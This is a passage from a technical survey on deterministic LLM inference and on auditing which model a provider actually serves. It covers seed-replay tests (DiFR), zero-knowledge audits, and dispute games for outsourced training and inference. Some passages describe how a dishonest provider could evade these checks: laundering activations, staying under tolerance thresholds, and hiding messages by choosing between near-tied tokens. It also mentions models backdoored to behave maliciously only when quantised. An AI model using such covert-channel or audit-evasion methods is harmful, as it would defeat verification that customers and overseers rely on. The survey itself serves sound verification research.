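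*Detent* (November 2026) still lets general programs such as vLLM and SGLang choose between batch-invariant kernels, but prevents them from using information about the batch to do so. The paper reports nearly the same speed as the unmodified programs, which suggests that the large slowdowns in SGLang came more from its early kernels than from batch invariance itself.

### Replaying tokens in a fixed shape

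Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, keeps the ordinary kernels and generates tokens at full speed in batches of any size. It then checks the tokens by running the model again on a fixed number of them at once. This check relies on most kernels using the same summation order whenever the input has the same dimensions, so LLM-42 adds dummy tokens if too few remain at the end of an answer.

Suppose the server has one confirmed token and has generated three more. The checking pass runs the model on all four and computes which token should follow each. If its first three results match the three generated tokens, the server keeps those tokens and adds the fourth result. If the second generated token doesn't match, the server keeps the first, replaces the second with the checking pass's result, and discards the third. It also replaces the intermediate values it had stored for these tokens with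 those from the checking pass, since small differences in them could affect later tokens. Every pass confirms at least one new token, so the server can't get stuck.

Checking many tokens at once uses the GPU efficiently, but a mismatch then wastes more work. In one test, the server generated 6.8% of its tokens unnecessarily when it checked 32 at a time and 46.4% when it checked 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check short stretches from several requests together, for example 32 tokens from each of eight.

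When one of 11 requests had to be repeatable, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second, close to the normal rate of 931. When every request had to be repeatable, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other. However, each of the prototype's checks briefly stops all other requests, and the server can't reuse stored work from earlier turns of a conversation.

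This arrangement suits an evaluator who shares a server with ordinary customers, because only the evaluator's requests need checking. But the customers' answers come from the fast kernels unchecked, so they may differ from the answers the evaluator saw.

### The same answer on different GPUs

Neither batch-invariant kernels nor LLM-42 guarantees the same answer on another type of GPU. Running everything in float32 makes differences rare. For one reasoning model on MATH500, Yuan and colleagues found that over 90% of answers changed between configurations in bfloat16, but only 2.2% did in float32. However, float32 takes about twice as much memory and time as bfloat16. Their remedy, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each layer to float32 just before using it. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full float32, and fewer than 3.4% of the answers changed.

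Cooper and colleagues point out that LayerCast reduces rounding errors but doesn't eliminate them. The GPUs still add numbers in different orders, and no level of precision prevents every flip, because some near-ties are always closer than the remaining error. Making the errors ten times smaller makes flips about ten times rarer.

Cooper and colleagues' system, ReproFuse, uses the same summation order for matrix multiplication on every GPU. It splits a long sum into a number of parts that depends only on the sum's length, and always combines the parts in the same order. It also avoids tensor cores, whose arithmetic differs between generations, and uses the GPU's ordinary float32 units, which follow the IEEE standard. It doesn't let the software time several kernel configurations and pick the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues allowed this, the software picked the same configuration on the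 A100, L40S and H100 for only three of nine matrix sizes.

They compared the three GPUs on 12 combinations of model and test.

| Method | Problems with a different text on at least one pair of GPUs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary bfloat16 | 31% to 100% |
| LayerCast | 0% to 0.51% |
| ReproFuse | 0% to 0.08% |

The 0.08% was a single school math problem whose final answer stayed the same. The difference came from the H100's attention kernel, which ReproFuse doesn't replace. ReproFuse is also batch-invariant while the server generates tokens for up to 64 requests.

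It ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. But avoiding tensor cores slows matrix multiplication. Compared with the tensor cores' less precise arithmetic, multiplications took 2.4 times as long for generating tokens and 5.6 times as long for reading prompts. An evaluator who can use the original type of GPU may not need to accept this slowdown, since Cankaya got bitwise identical results by fixing the hardware, software and settings.

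Cooper and colleagues also found a difference caused by the prompt rather than by arithmetic. The standard prompt for one Llama model includes the current date, so the input changed when tests ran past midnight. In one comparison, as many as 37.6% of the problems appeared to depend on the GPU for this reason alone. Evaluators should check that the inputs were identical before attributing a changed answer to rounding.

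### A precision fault in Anthropic's service

A precision error can also do more damage than flipping a near-tie. In August and September 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, reported that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report on the company's status site, confirms the problem and announces a technical postmortem on 17 September. InfoQ (2025) summarises the three bugs described in the postmortem. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, another was a faulty setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, and the third involved numerical precision on the TPUs.

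Claude's software chooses each token at random from the most likely ones, so it first has to find them. The model calculated the probabilities in bfloat16, but the TPU could carry out some of the later steps in float32. Different parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most likely. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero, and added a workaround. The fault in 2025 came from a fast, approximate method of finding the top tokens. A hidden bug in the TPU compiler could make this method return wrong results. The fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

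In an ordinary near-tie, the model picks a token that is almost as likely as the best one. With this fault, the program could drop the best token and continue with a much worse one. According to an unofficial summary, *a postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic switched to an exact method with higher precision. Anthropic also restored the earlier software for Claude Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it couldn't reproduce the fault there.

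The fault reached users, so Anthropic's evaluations evidently didn't catch it in time. A problem that affects only some requests can be hard to detect in an average score. The routing error, for example, affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. If accuracy on those requests had fallen by ten points, the average would have fallen by only 1.6 points, which is less than the standard error of 2.2 points for 500 questions at 50% accuracy.

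Testing Claude through another company's cloud would not have revealed the compiler bug either, because the bug didn't affect third-party platforms. A more sensitive test would send the same prompts to each type of hardware in use and compare the token probabilities. If a token with a probability of 90% on one chip is missing from the list on another, rounding noise can't explain the difference.

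## Checking which model a provider serves from its outputs

A missing token can expose a serious fault, but a customer may want to detect subtler changes. A provider can save money by serving a smaller model, or the right model stored in fewer bits. Storing the model in fewer bits may alter its answers only slightly more than switching GPUs does.

Some providers do serve a very different model from the one they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They identified 17 of these services in the code of 187 academic papers and tested eight models from each of three. Eleven of the 24 failed a fingerprint test, a way to infer which model is running from its answers to chosen prompts. On a set of medical exam questions, one Google model scored about 84% through Google's own service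 and about 37% through the resellers. Rounding can't explain a gap that large, although the score alone doesn't show which model gave the answers.

### Tests that need only text

The earlier tests use only the service's text, which they compare with text from a trusted copy of the model. Model equality testing collects several answers to each prompt from both and measures how much the two sets differ. The rank-based uniformity test takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from the trusted copy, then finds where the service's answer ranks among them by probability. If both run the same model, every rank is equally likely.

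These comparisons are difficult because honest providers choose different temperatures, add hidden system prompts or penalise repeated words. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adapted both tests to accept such settings. In audits of 200 requests, neither adapted test detected a provider that answered 10% of requests with another model.

Their own test measures how unlikely each answer is under the claimed model, after adjusting for the temperature, and counts the very unlikely ones. To set the threshold, they simulated honest audits under 16 to 19 configurations, found the count that 95% of audits did not exceed in each configuration, and took the highest. For short answers from one Qwen model, the threshold was 7 out of 200. The test raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on each of 26 honest services. It caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings,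 but in one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it almost never detected the change.

This test isn't meant to catch lower precision, since the configurations it accepts include 4-bit weights. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) looked for exactly that change in a small Qwen model. With a prompt that allowed many different answers, 42% of the 4-bit answers gave the substitution away. With a more predictable prompt only 6% did, about the same as the false-alarm rate of 5%. If a provider substitutes a share ε of its answers and a share q of those are recognisable, an auditor who accepts a chance δ of missing the substitution needs about

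ln(1/δ) / (εq)

requests. For ε = 0.1, q = 0.42 and δ = 0.05, that is 72 requests.

### Replaying the provider's random choices

Black-box tests have to allow for every answer the model could plausibly have given. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) rules out most of these answers by fixing the random seed, the starting value from which a program generates its random numbers.

Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number to each logit and taking the token with the highest total. The program draws these numbers from a distribution that gives each token its intended probability of being chosen, and multiplies them by the temperature before adding them. An auditor who uses the same seed, sampling program and settings as the provider gets the same random numbers, so the two sides' totals can differ only if their logits differ.

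In Token-DiFR, the auditor runs the prompt and the provider's finished answer through a trusted copy of the model, which gives the logits at every position in a single pass. The trusted copy predicts each token from the provider's own preceding tokens, so one changed word doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. The pass typically processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating the answer would.

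Each token's score is the highest total minus the total for the token the provider returned. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the trusted copy gives "have" a logit of 20.0 and "know" 19.5. The seed adds 0.3 to the first and 0.7 to the second, for totals of 20.3 and 20.2. The score is 0 if the provider returned "have" and 0.1 if it returned "know", a difference that rounding could easily explain. A token with a total of 14.3 would score 6, which would need another explanation. The auditor caps extreme scores, then averages over many tokens.

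In honest runs of two models with 8 billion weights, about 99% of the tokens matched the auditor's prediction. With 4-bit weights, about 92% matched. Using the right seed accounts for only part of this agreement. When Karvonen and colleagues deliberately used the wrong seed, 76 to 85% of tokens still matched, because a language model often gives one token nearly all the probability. Most tokens therefore provide little evidence, so the auditor needs hundreds or thousands of them.

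The seed also prevents a simple form of cheating. If a test only measures how probable the tokens are, a provider can pass it with a quantised model by adjusting the temperature until the average matches the expected value. With this adjustment, such a test did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the quantised model.

### A stronger signal from activations

Two models can choose the same token even though their internal values, called activations, differ. A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares the activations directly. Each token usually has more than 4,000 of them at the point of comparison, which is too many to send with every answer. The provider therefore multiplies them by a random matrix to get a short list of, for example, 8 numbers. Random projections of this kind roughly preserve the relative distances between lists. The auditor applies the same matrix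 to the trusted copy's activations and measures the distance between the two short lists.

Karvonen and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using answers of up to 512 tokens to 2,000 prompts. Their honest runs used A100 and H200 GPUs, one or four at a time, and two serving programs. In each altered run, they changed one setting, such as the precision of the weights or of the KV cache, where the server stores results computed for earlier tokens.

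They report the results as AUC, the chance that a batch of tokens from an altered run scores higher than an honest batch. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column below covers only thresholds with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, and 0.5 again means guessing. The figures are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models.

| Change | Method | Tokens | AUC | AUC, false alarms at most 1% |
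|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | Token-DiFR | 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 |
| 4-bit weights | Token-DiFR | 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | Activation-DiFR | 2 | 1.000 | 0.985 |
| 8-bit KV cache | Token-DiFR | 1,000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 8-bit KV cache | Token-DiFR | 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit KV cache | Activation-DiFR | 16 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Wrong seed | Token-DiFR | 100 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
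| Wrong seed | Activation-DiFR | 16 | 0.867 | 0.506 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Token-DiFR | 10,000 | 0.769 | 0.498 |

The paper's main claim is that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit weights within 300 tokens. An auditor who needs to keep false accusations rare should plan for about 1,000. For the two smaller models, detecting 4-bit weights took 100 to 500 tokens, and detecting the 8-bit cache took 1,000 to 5,000.

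Activation-DiFR needs far fewer tokens to detect a change in the weights, but it can't check how the provider chose the tokens. A provider could generate the answer with a cheaper model, run the finished text through the right model, and send the activations from that run. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, calls this "laundering". Karvonen and colleagues argue that it saves nothing, because the provider has to run the right model anyway. That seems too strong, because a model processes finished text much faster than it generates new text. Their advice to use both methods together is sound, since the seed would expose most answers written by another model.

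At a temperature of zero there is no randomness to match, so an auditor can check any provider of a public model without the provider's help. Karvonen and colleagues checked five services that offered Llama 3.1 8B this way in November 2025. Groq's scores were consistent with the nearly 16-bit version it advertised, and Silicon Flow's with its advertised 8-bit version. The other three differed more from the 16-bit reference, but two of them used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score shows that something differs from the reference, but not that the provider cheated. A low score can also mislead, because a dishonest provider could use the right model only for requests at temperature zero.

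### How honest variation sets the threshold

The auditor still has to decide what average score counts as suspicious. Suppose that honest scores average 0.002 per token with a standard deviation of 0.04, and that an 8-bit KV cache raises the average to 0.012 and the standard deviation to 0.10. These figures are invented but close to those for Qwen3-8B. The shift of 0.010 is a quarter of the standard deviation of the honest scores, so one token's score is almost useless for telling the two cases apart. Averaging over n tokens divides both standard deviations by √n.

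If the averages are roughly normally distributed, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the honest average gives 1% false alarms. To catch 99% of the altered batches, the threshold must also be 2.33 standard deviations below their average:

0.002 + 2.33 × 0.04/√n = 0.012 − 2.33 × 0.10/√n.

The solution is n ≈ 1,060 tokens, with a threshold of about 0.0049. Detecting a shift half as large would take four times as many tokens. In practice, most scores are zero and a few are large, so the number needed is probably somewhat higher.

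Suppose that honest runs on another type of GPU average 0.006. An auditor who doesn't know which GPU the provider uses has to set the threshold above 0.006, and detecting the 8-bit cache then takes about 3,000 tokens. A smaller change, which raises the average on the first GPU from 0.002 to 0.005, goes undetected however many tokens the auditor checks, because the measured average settles near 0.005, below the threshold. If the auditor knew that the provider used the first GPU, the threshold could be much lower, and about 4,900 tokens would be enough to detect the smaller change (assuming a standard deviation of 0.05 for runs with that change).

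Extra data therefore reduces the noise from individual tokens but not the differences between honest systems. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) similarly found that repeated samples couldn't correct a badly placed threshold in multi-step AI workflows.

The failure to detect the temperature change in Qwen3-30B-A3B is a real example. The auditor's reference ran on an H200. Honest runs on a single A100 had an average score of 0.02, while runs at the wrong temperature on an H200 averaged less than 0.005. Even 10,000 tokens weren't enough to detect the change when the pool included honest runs from both GPUs, but a few thousand were enough when the provider's and auditor's systems matched. A different statistic can also help, since the probability of the tokens, which Token-DiFR ignores, revealed the change.

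An honest system running Qwen3-30B-A3B in Transformers was noisier still, with an average score of 0.06 before extreme scores were capped, compared with 0.05 for the 4-bit version in vLLM. Karvonen and colleagues left the Transformers runs out of their main pool because they considered the differences too large to count as harmless. When they included them, the 8-bit cache became hard to detect, but the 4-bit weights did not. Auditors can't use a statistical procedure to decide which differences count as harmless, because that depends on what customers should accept.

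The reference also has to match the precision the provider advertises. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* applied Token-DiFR to models that looked harmless at full precision but behaved maliciously once quantised. The test also flagged clean 4-bit models when the reference was full-precision. With a trusted 4-bit reference, it flagged every malicious model tested and none of the clean ones.

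### Auditing a model whose weights are secret

Neither DiFR method works for outside auditors if the provider keeps the weights secret. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the provider runs the comparison itself and proves the result.

The check compares the deployed model with a high-precision run of the claimed model. This run is made to follow the deployed model's choices, so it continues from the same tokens and, in models that use only some of their parts for each token, uses the same parts. At each choice, the check measures the distance between the two sets of logits. This can be the total variation distance between the resulting probabilities, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. If one run gives two tokens 50% each and the other gives them 53% and 47%, the distance is 0.03. The logit distance distribution describes how often distances of each size occur.

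Rounding in an honest run produces many tiny distances but very few large ones. The table shows the share of distances above 0.1.

| Claimed model | Honest bfloat16 | 8-bit version | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0066% | 1.6% | not tested |

Before an audit, the provider publishes a hash of the claimed model's weights, which commits it to that model. With every answer, it sends a hash of the logits it used. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and asks for a proof only after receiving the answer. By then, if the provider changed the logits, they would no longer match the hash it sent.

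The provider must then prove that the tokens follow from the committed logits, that the reference logits come from the committed weights, and that the answer and the number of tokens billed match the recorded choices. The proof also covers the distances. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that reveals nothing beyond the truth of a statement, lets the auditor learn the distribution without seeing the weights.

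An answer counts as suspicious if too many of its distances are large. Guo and colleagues chose the limits on one set of prompts and tested them on others. The limits flagged 42 to 99% of the answers from a smaller model but only 1.3 to 10.3% of those from an 8-bit version. No honest answer exceeded them. Since the tests covered only a few thousand answers, the estimated false-alarm rate of less than 1 in 100,000 is an extrapolation. All the tests used a single type of GPU, so they don't show how much mixed hardware would widen the distribution of distances for honest answers.

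An auditor who checks many answers can catch a cheating provider even if each check has a low chance of detecting it. Guo and colleagues suggest running 3,000 randomly timed audits a day and rejecting a provider with more than three suspicious answers. An honest provider would fail on fewer than one day in 10 million. A provider that cheats on 10% of requests, with a 1% chance of detection each time, would average three suspicious answers a day and fail on about 35% of days. Its chance of passing every day for a month is around 2 in a million.

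A provider that cheats less often is much less likely to be caught. If it cheated on 1% of requests, it would fail on only about 1 day in 3,800 and have a 91% chance of passing every day for a year. If the auditor added up the results for 30 days and allowed up to six suspicious answers, it would catch this provider about 80% of the time, and an honest provider would still fail less than once in 10,000 months.

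Storing and hashing the data slows an honest server by at most 1%. Proving an answer takes 400 to 900 times as long as generating it. If the auditor checks 1 answer in 100,000, the proofs add less than 1% to the total computing time. At that rate, a service with 300 million requests a day would have 3,000 audits a day. For a service with only 100,000 requests a day, the proofs for 3,000 audits would take at least 12 times as long as all the ordinary work.

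These times come from a prototype that runs the reference model in a TEE on an ordinary processor instead of using zero-knowledge proofs. The auditor therefore has to trust the chip's manufacturer, although the abstract describes auditing "without trusted hardware". Cryptographic proofs would remove that dependence but require much more computation. Karvonen and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a Llama model with 13 billion weights. Such systems also normally prove the computation of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. Song points out that this version's outputs can differ from those of the floating-point model that customers use, in which case an honest provider can't produce a valid proof.

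### What a tolerance lets through

A dishonest provider can hide changes within whatever tolerance the auditor allows for honest variation. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), which checks matrix products in hardware benchmarks, treats the tolerance as equal to the room for hidden changes. On one version of the H200, the tolerance was 0.1% of the output for 16-bit numbers and 0.5% for 8-bit numbers.

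A provider that wants to save money can have considerable room to cheat without failing the check. In the example with two GPUs, it could use the 8-bit cache for just under 40% of its tokens and keep its average below 0.006. Cryptography doesn't solve this problem by itself. With the default settings of Song's system, a provider could skip almost half of the computational work in every answer and still pass. Reducing the share it could skip to 10% requires 2,073 samples per proof instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much work per proof.

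Cankaya is more concerned about an adversary who might use the freedom to hide messages in the output or run unreported work alongside the declared requests. Suppose the auditor would accept either of two tokens at 2% of positions. By choosing between them, the provider could hide 20 bits in a 1,000-token answer, enough for a short code word. The check therefore can't rule out small leaks, but it makes large ones very slow. Leaking a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights this way would take 6.4 trillion tokens.

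Neither the average score nor 3,000 random audits would be likely to reveal a change that affected only one request in a million. Guo and colleagues assume the provider wants to save money and cheats on at least 10% of requests. They argue that it would gain nothing by fabricating better logits, because any cheap method of producing them would itself be a better cheap model. That argument is reasonable for a provider cutting costs, but it doesn't apply to one with another motive.

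Auditors often have to rely on statistical checks because exact recomputation is impractical. It requires a record of the whole deployment environment, along with matching hardware or a simulation of it, and providers use different GPUs, serving programs and custom kernels. Karvonen and colleagues therefore expect statistical checks to remain necessary when customers compare providers that don't share one fixed system. A customer can also check whether a service uses 4-bit weights without reproducing its outputs bit for bit.

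A statistical check is probably good enough for that customer, because the changes that save a provider the most tend to be the easiest to detect. It isn't enough for an auditor who suspects hidden messages or a rare, deliberate change. Both the customer and the auditor could use a narrower tolerance if they knew which GPU and software produced each answer. They can't rely on the provider's word for this, because a dishonest provider could claim to use the noisiest system on the list. A signed report from the GPU would make that lie much harder.

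## Settling disputes over outsourced training and inference

A statistical test such as DiFR can show that a provider's answers differ from the right model's on average, but it can't prove that a particular result is wrong. A customer who pays a company to train a model receives only one result, and may want to reject it. The customer could hire a second company to repeat the job, but if the two results differed, somebody would still have to decide which was right.

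Optimistic verification accepts a result unless someone objects. The provider delivers the result with a commitment, usually a hash, and often puts down a deposit. For a set period, anyone may recompute the job and challenge the result. If someone does, the two sides search for a point where their computations diverge, a referee repeats only that small piece, and the side that was wrong loses its deposit. According to *Game of Coding* (2026), the challenge period often lasts several days, so the customer can't treat a result as final until then.

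The deposit has to be large compared with the gain from cheating. If a provider saves $1 by cheating on a job and has a 5% chance of getting caught, it must stand to lose more than $20.

### Ten comparisons for 1,024 steps

Suppose a training run has 1,024 steps, each of which updates the weights. An auditor repeats the run, and both sides keep a hash of the weights after every step. They agree on the starting weights but not on the final ones, so they compare their hashes for step 512. If the hashes match, they search the second half of the run next, and otherwise the first half. Each comparison halves the range, so ten comparisons (2¹⁰ = 1,024) leave a single step whose starting weights both sides accept and whose result they dispute. The referee runs that step, which is less than 0.1% of the job, and sees whose hash is right. A run of a million steps would need 20 comparisons.

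Neither side can alter its hashes during the search, because each has already committed to all of them with a Merkle tree. To build the tree, a program hashes the 1,024 hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash, the root, remains. A party can prove that a hash belongs to the tree by revealing ten others, one from each level, which total 320 bytes with SHA-256.

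One training step of a large model may still be too much for the referee to recompute. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) therefore continues the search inside the step. Both sides list the step's operations in a fixed order, with hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs, and find the first operation where the lists differ. The referee can settle a disagreement about the inputs by checking hashes, and has to run the operation only if the outputs differ. Running one operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

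Hashing a model after every step would also be slow, since each hash takes about 15 seconds for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. In Verde, a trainer might instead save 20 checkpoints. If a dispute arises, the trainer repeats only the disputed stretch, saving 20 new checkpoints within it, and continues narrowing the stretch this way until it is a single step. In total, the trainer repeats less than 6% of the training.

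These dispute games assume that honest computations match in every bit. Blockchains, where the games became popular, can rely on this because their programs run on virtual machines with exactly defined instructions, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains. Honest computations on GPUs may not match. Suppose the trainer and the auditor both follow the instructions, but at step 300 their GPUs add a sum in different orders, which changes the last bit of one weight. Their hashes for step 300 then look unrelated, because hashes don't show how similar two files are, and the later weights differ too. The search compares steps 512, 256, 384 and so on until it correctly identifies step 300. The referee repeats that step and gets the trainer's bits, the auditor's bits or neither, depending on the referee's own GPU, so at least one honest party loses its deposit.

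### Proof-of-learning and its tolerance

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), an early method for checking training, allowed for such differences with a tolerance. (This Jia is not the one who tested MIPVerify.) It was meant to let trainers prove that they had done the work behind a model, for instance in a dispute over who owned it. The trainer saves a checkpoint of the weights every k steps and records the settings and training examples used at each step. The auditor checks where the initial weights came from, then measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints. For each epoch, or pass through the data, the auditor repeats the training only for the few intervals where the weights moved most. An interval passes if the auditor's weights end up within a distance δ of the checkpoint saved at its end.

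Jia and colleagues chose the largest moves because genuine training tends to make small ones, while someone who invents checkpoints to save work is likely to leave big gaps between them. The check takes fairly little compute. For a run of 10 epochs with 1,000 steps each, a checkpoint every 100 steps and two checks per epoch, the auditor repeats 2,000 of the 10,000 steps.

The weakness is the tolerance δ, which has to be calibrated for each case because it depends on the hardware, model, data and checkpoint interval. Jia and colleagues suggest using the average size of a few ordinary training updates, which makes δ about as large as real progress in training. A forger can pass by supplying checkpoints that are close enough, without reproducing the training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that later researchers found ways to produce false proofs that pass using little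 compute.

Earlier designs compared whole sets of weights with a single tolerance. Later designs either make honest runs match exactly or apply a tolerance to one operation at a time, where differences between honest runs are far smaller.

### Recording which way a number rounds

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found a way to train a model to identical weights on different types of GPU. They compute each layer in float64 and round its output to float32. A different summation order usually changes only the last bits of a float64 number, and rounding discards those bits.

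Rounding to float32 fails to make the trainer's and auditor's results match when a number lies almost halfway between two float32 values. For example, if both round to whole numbers, and the trainer's GPU computes 7.501 while the auditor's computes 7.499, the results round to 8 and 7, and the two runs drift apart from there. To prevent this, the trainer records that it rounded up, and the auditor then rounds up to 8 as well.

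The auditor mustn't copy the trainer everywhere, though. If the trainer's GPU gets 7.001 and the auditor's gets 6.999, both round to 7, but one rounds down and the other up. An auditor who copied "down" would end up with 6. The full procedure avoids this with a threshold:

1. The trainer computes a layer's output in float64.
2. If a number is further than the threshold from the float32 value it rounds to, the trainer logs "up" or "down". Otherwise the trainer logs "ignore".
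3. The trainer rounds the numbers and passes them to the next layer. The backward pass works the same way.
4. Every few steps, the trainer hashes the weights and adds the hash to a Merkle tree.
5. The auditor repeats the training with the same data order, random numbers and settings. Where the auditor's number rounds in the opposite direction from a logged "up" or "down", the auditor switches to the neighbouring float32 value.
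6. The two sides compare the roots of their trees, and search for the disputed step if the roots differ.

Let s be the spacing between float32 numbers and d the largest difference between two GPUs. The threshold must be at least d, or the auditor may copy a direction in cases like 7.001 and 6.999. It must also be less than s/2 − d, or the trainer may fail to log a case like 7.501 and 7.499. Both conditions can hold only if d is less than a quarter of s. Srivastava and colleagues found d to be this small in the layers they tested, but Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees it.

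In tests of every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs (the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti), the trainer and the auditor finished with identical weights. Rounding without the log wasn't enough to make the weights match.

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 23 million | 117 million |
| Task | Training from scratch on CIFAR-10, 100 epochs | Fine-tuning on Shakespeare, 1 epoch |
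| Compressed log per step | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |

The log is already compact, since each entry has three possible values and five entries fit in one byte (3⁵ = 243, and a byte can hold 256 values). Even so, the log for the ResNet-50 run, which has about 78,000 steps, would take up around 7.5 terabytes, while the model itself takes up less than a tenth of a gigabyte. Srivastava and colleagues point out that saving GPT-2's weights at every step would take 2.78 GB each time, 140 times as much as the log. But proof-of-learning doesn't need a checkpoint at every step, and saving one every 100 steps would average about 28 MB per step, not much more than the log.

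Nearly all of the log turns out to be unnecessary. In a typical ResNet-50 step, the auditor changed about 25 numbers out of roughly 456 million logged. The trainer can't tell in advance which 25, because that depends on the auditor's GPU.

The slowdown may be larger than the times in the table suggest. The comparison run left out the rounding and the logging, and Srivastava and colleagues list the overhead of higher precision as a separate limitation, so ordinary float32 training could be much faster than the baseline. They also found a problem unrelated to rounding. Different GPUs with the same seed produced different random numbers when generating more than 40,960 at once, so the researchers had to generate large batches in smaller pieces.

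A dishonest trainer that knows the auditor's GPU in advance can work out where the auditor will be close to a midpoint, and log either "up" or "down" there. With n such places, the trainer can choose among 2ⁿ possible models. All of them come from the correct data and settings, so this is a poor way to plant a backdoor. The models also differ very little. Changing the GPU moved the final weights by a distance of about 1.1, while changing the order of the training data moved them by about 133.

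This argument depends on the auditor following the log only near a midpoint. The published pseudocode doesn't include such a test, so the auditor follows any logged direction that disagrees with the auditor's own rounding. A trainer could then shift far more numbers by one float32 step each. To prevent this, the auditor should reject a logged direction unless the auditor's own number is also close to the midpoint.

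Verde needs no log because it fixes the summation order. Its library, RepOps, computes each entry of a matrix product as a single running total, adding the terms in the same order on every GPU. The GPU can still work on different entries in parallel. For a Llama model with 1 billion weights on an A100, RepOps made inference 58% slower and training 67% slower than PyTorch with NVIDIA's optimised library. On the older T4, training took nearly five times as long. RepOps currently supports only float32, and each party has to run the model on a single GPU.

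### A tolerance for each operation

*TAO* lets providers keep NVIDIA's fast kernels and accepts small differences in results, with a separate tolerance for each operation, such as a matrix multiplication. It is mainly about running public models.

The model's owner publishes hashes of the weights and of the list of operations, together with the tolerances. A challenger who disputes an answer reruns the model and compares the results. If the results differ too much, the provider divides the list of operations into consecutive groups, and the challenger picks the first group whose outputs differ by more than the tolerances. They repeat this within the chosen group until one operation remains. The models tested had between 1,000 and 5,000 operations. Dividing the operations into two groups each round took 11 to 13 rounds, while dividing them into 12 or more groups took about three rounds for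 one model.

Two limits apply to the final operation. The wider one comes from the theory of rounding. In the earlier example with 4,096 float32 terms, the worst-case formula gives a limit of 0.24. TAO's developers prefer a version that treats rounding errors as independent and zero on average. Such errors partly cancel, so the limit grows with the square root of the number of terms and is 0.015 in this example. This version holds for each output with a probability of at least 99.93%, but a large matrix product has millions of outputs, so some could exceed the limit.

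The narrower limit comes from measurements. The developers ran 50 inputs per model on four types of GPU (RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100) and recorded how much each operation's outputs differed between them. For each point in the distribution of differences, such as the median, they took the largest value seen for any pair of GPUs and multiplied it by three. Suppose half of an operation's outputs never differed by more than 10⁻⁶, and none by more than 10⁻⁵. The limits are then 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the median difference and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for the largest. A provider who shifted every output by 2 × 10⁻⁵ would pass the check on the largest difference but fail the check on the median. For language models, the measured limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical ones.

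A provider loses the dispute outright if the error in its output exceeds the theoretical limit on rounding error. If the error is within that limit, a committee reruns the operation and votes on whether the output meets the measured limits. The vote works only if most of the committee is honest.

The settings TAO uses to make the software repeatable added 0.3% to the running time of Qwen3-8B. TAO also runs models in float32, which that figure excludes, so a provider that now serves a model in bfloat16 would face a much larger slowdown. A dispute requires the challenger to do a further 0.4 to 1.2 times the work of running the model once.

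### What a provider can do within the limits

The developers also studied a provider who knows all the limits and adds small, coordinated errors throughout the model to make a chosen answer win. The table shows how often this worked. The ranges cover five groups of target answers, from closest to winning to furthest away.

| Limit the provider had to respect | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
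|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case theoretical limit | 14.6–58.6% | 0% | 6.4–12.6% |
| Theoretical limit with independent errors | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Measured limits | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Measured limits, loosened threefold | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results in the top row are a strong reason not to rely on worst-case theory alone. The zeros for the measured limits are less reassuring than they look. Judging by the published percentages, even the closest group of targets for Qwen3-8B started about 18 logits behind the top token on average. The provider closed only about 0.8 logits of that gap, so the attack had no realistic chance of success.

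But a shift of 0.8 could easily change which token ranks first when the top two are nearly tied. Cooper and colleagues found about 1% of positions within 0.1 of a tie, so several per cent may be within 0.8. At those positions, a provider could probably choose between the two tokens without exceeding any limit. TAO's measured limits therefore seem to stop a provider from imposing an arbitrary answer, but they may leave enough freedom to hide a short message. A provider who only wants to save money would gain nothing by manipulating tokens this way, since calculating the errors takes far more work than running the model honestly.

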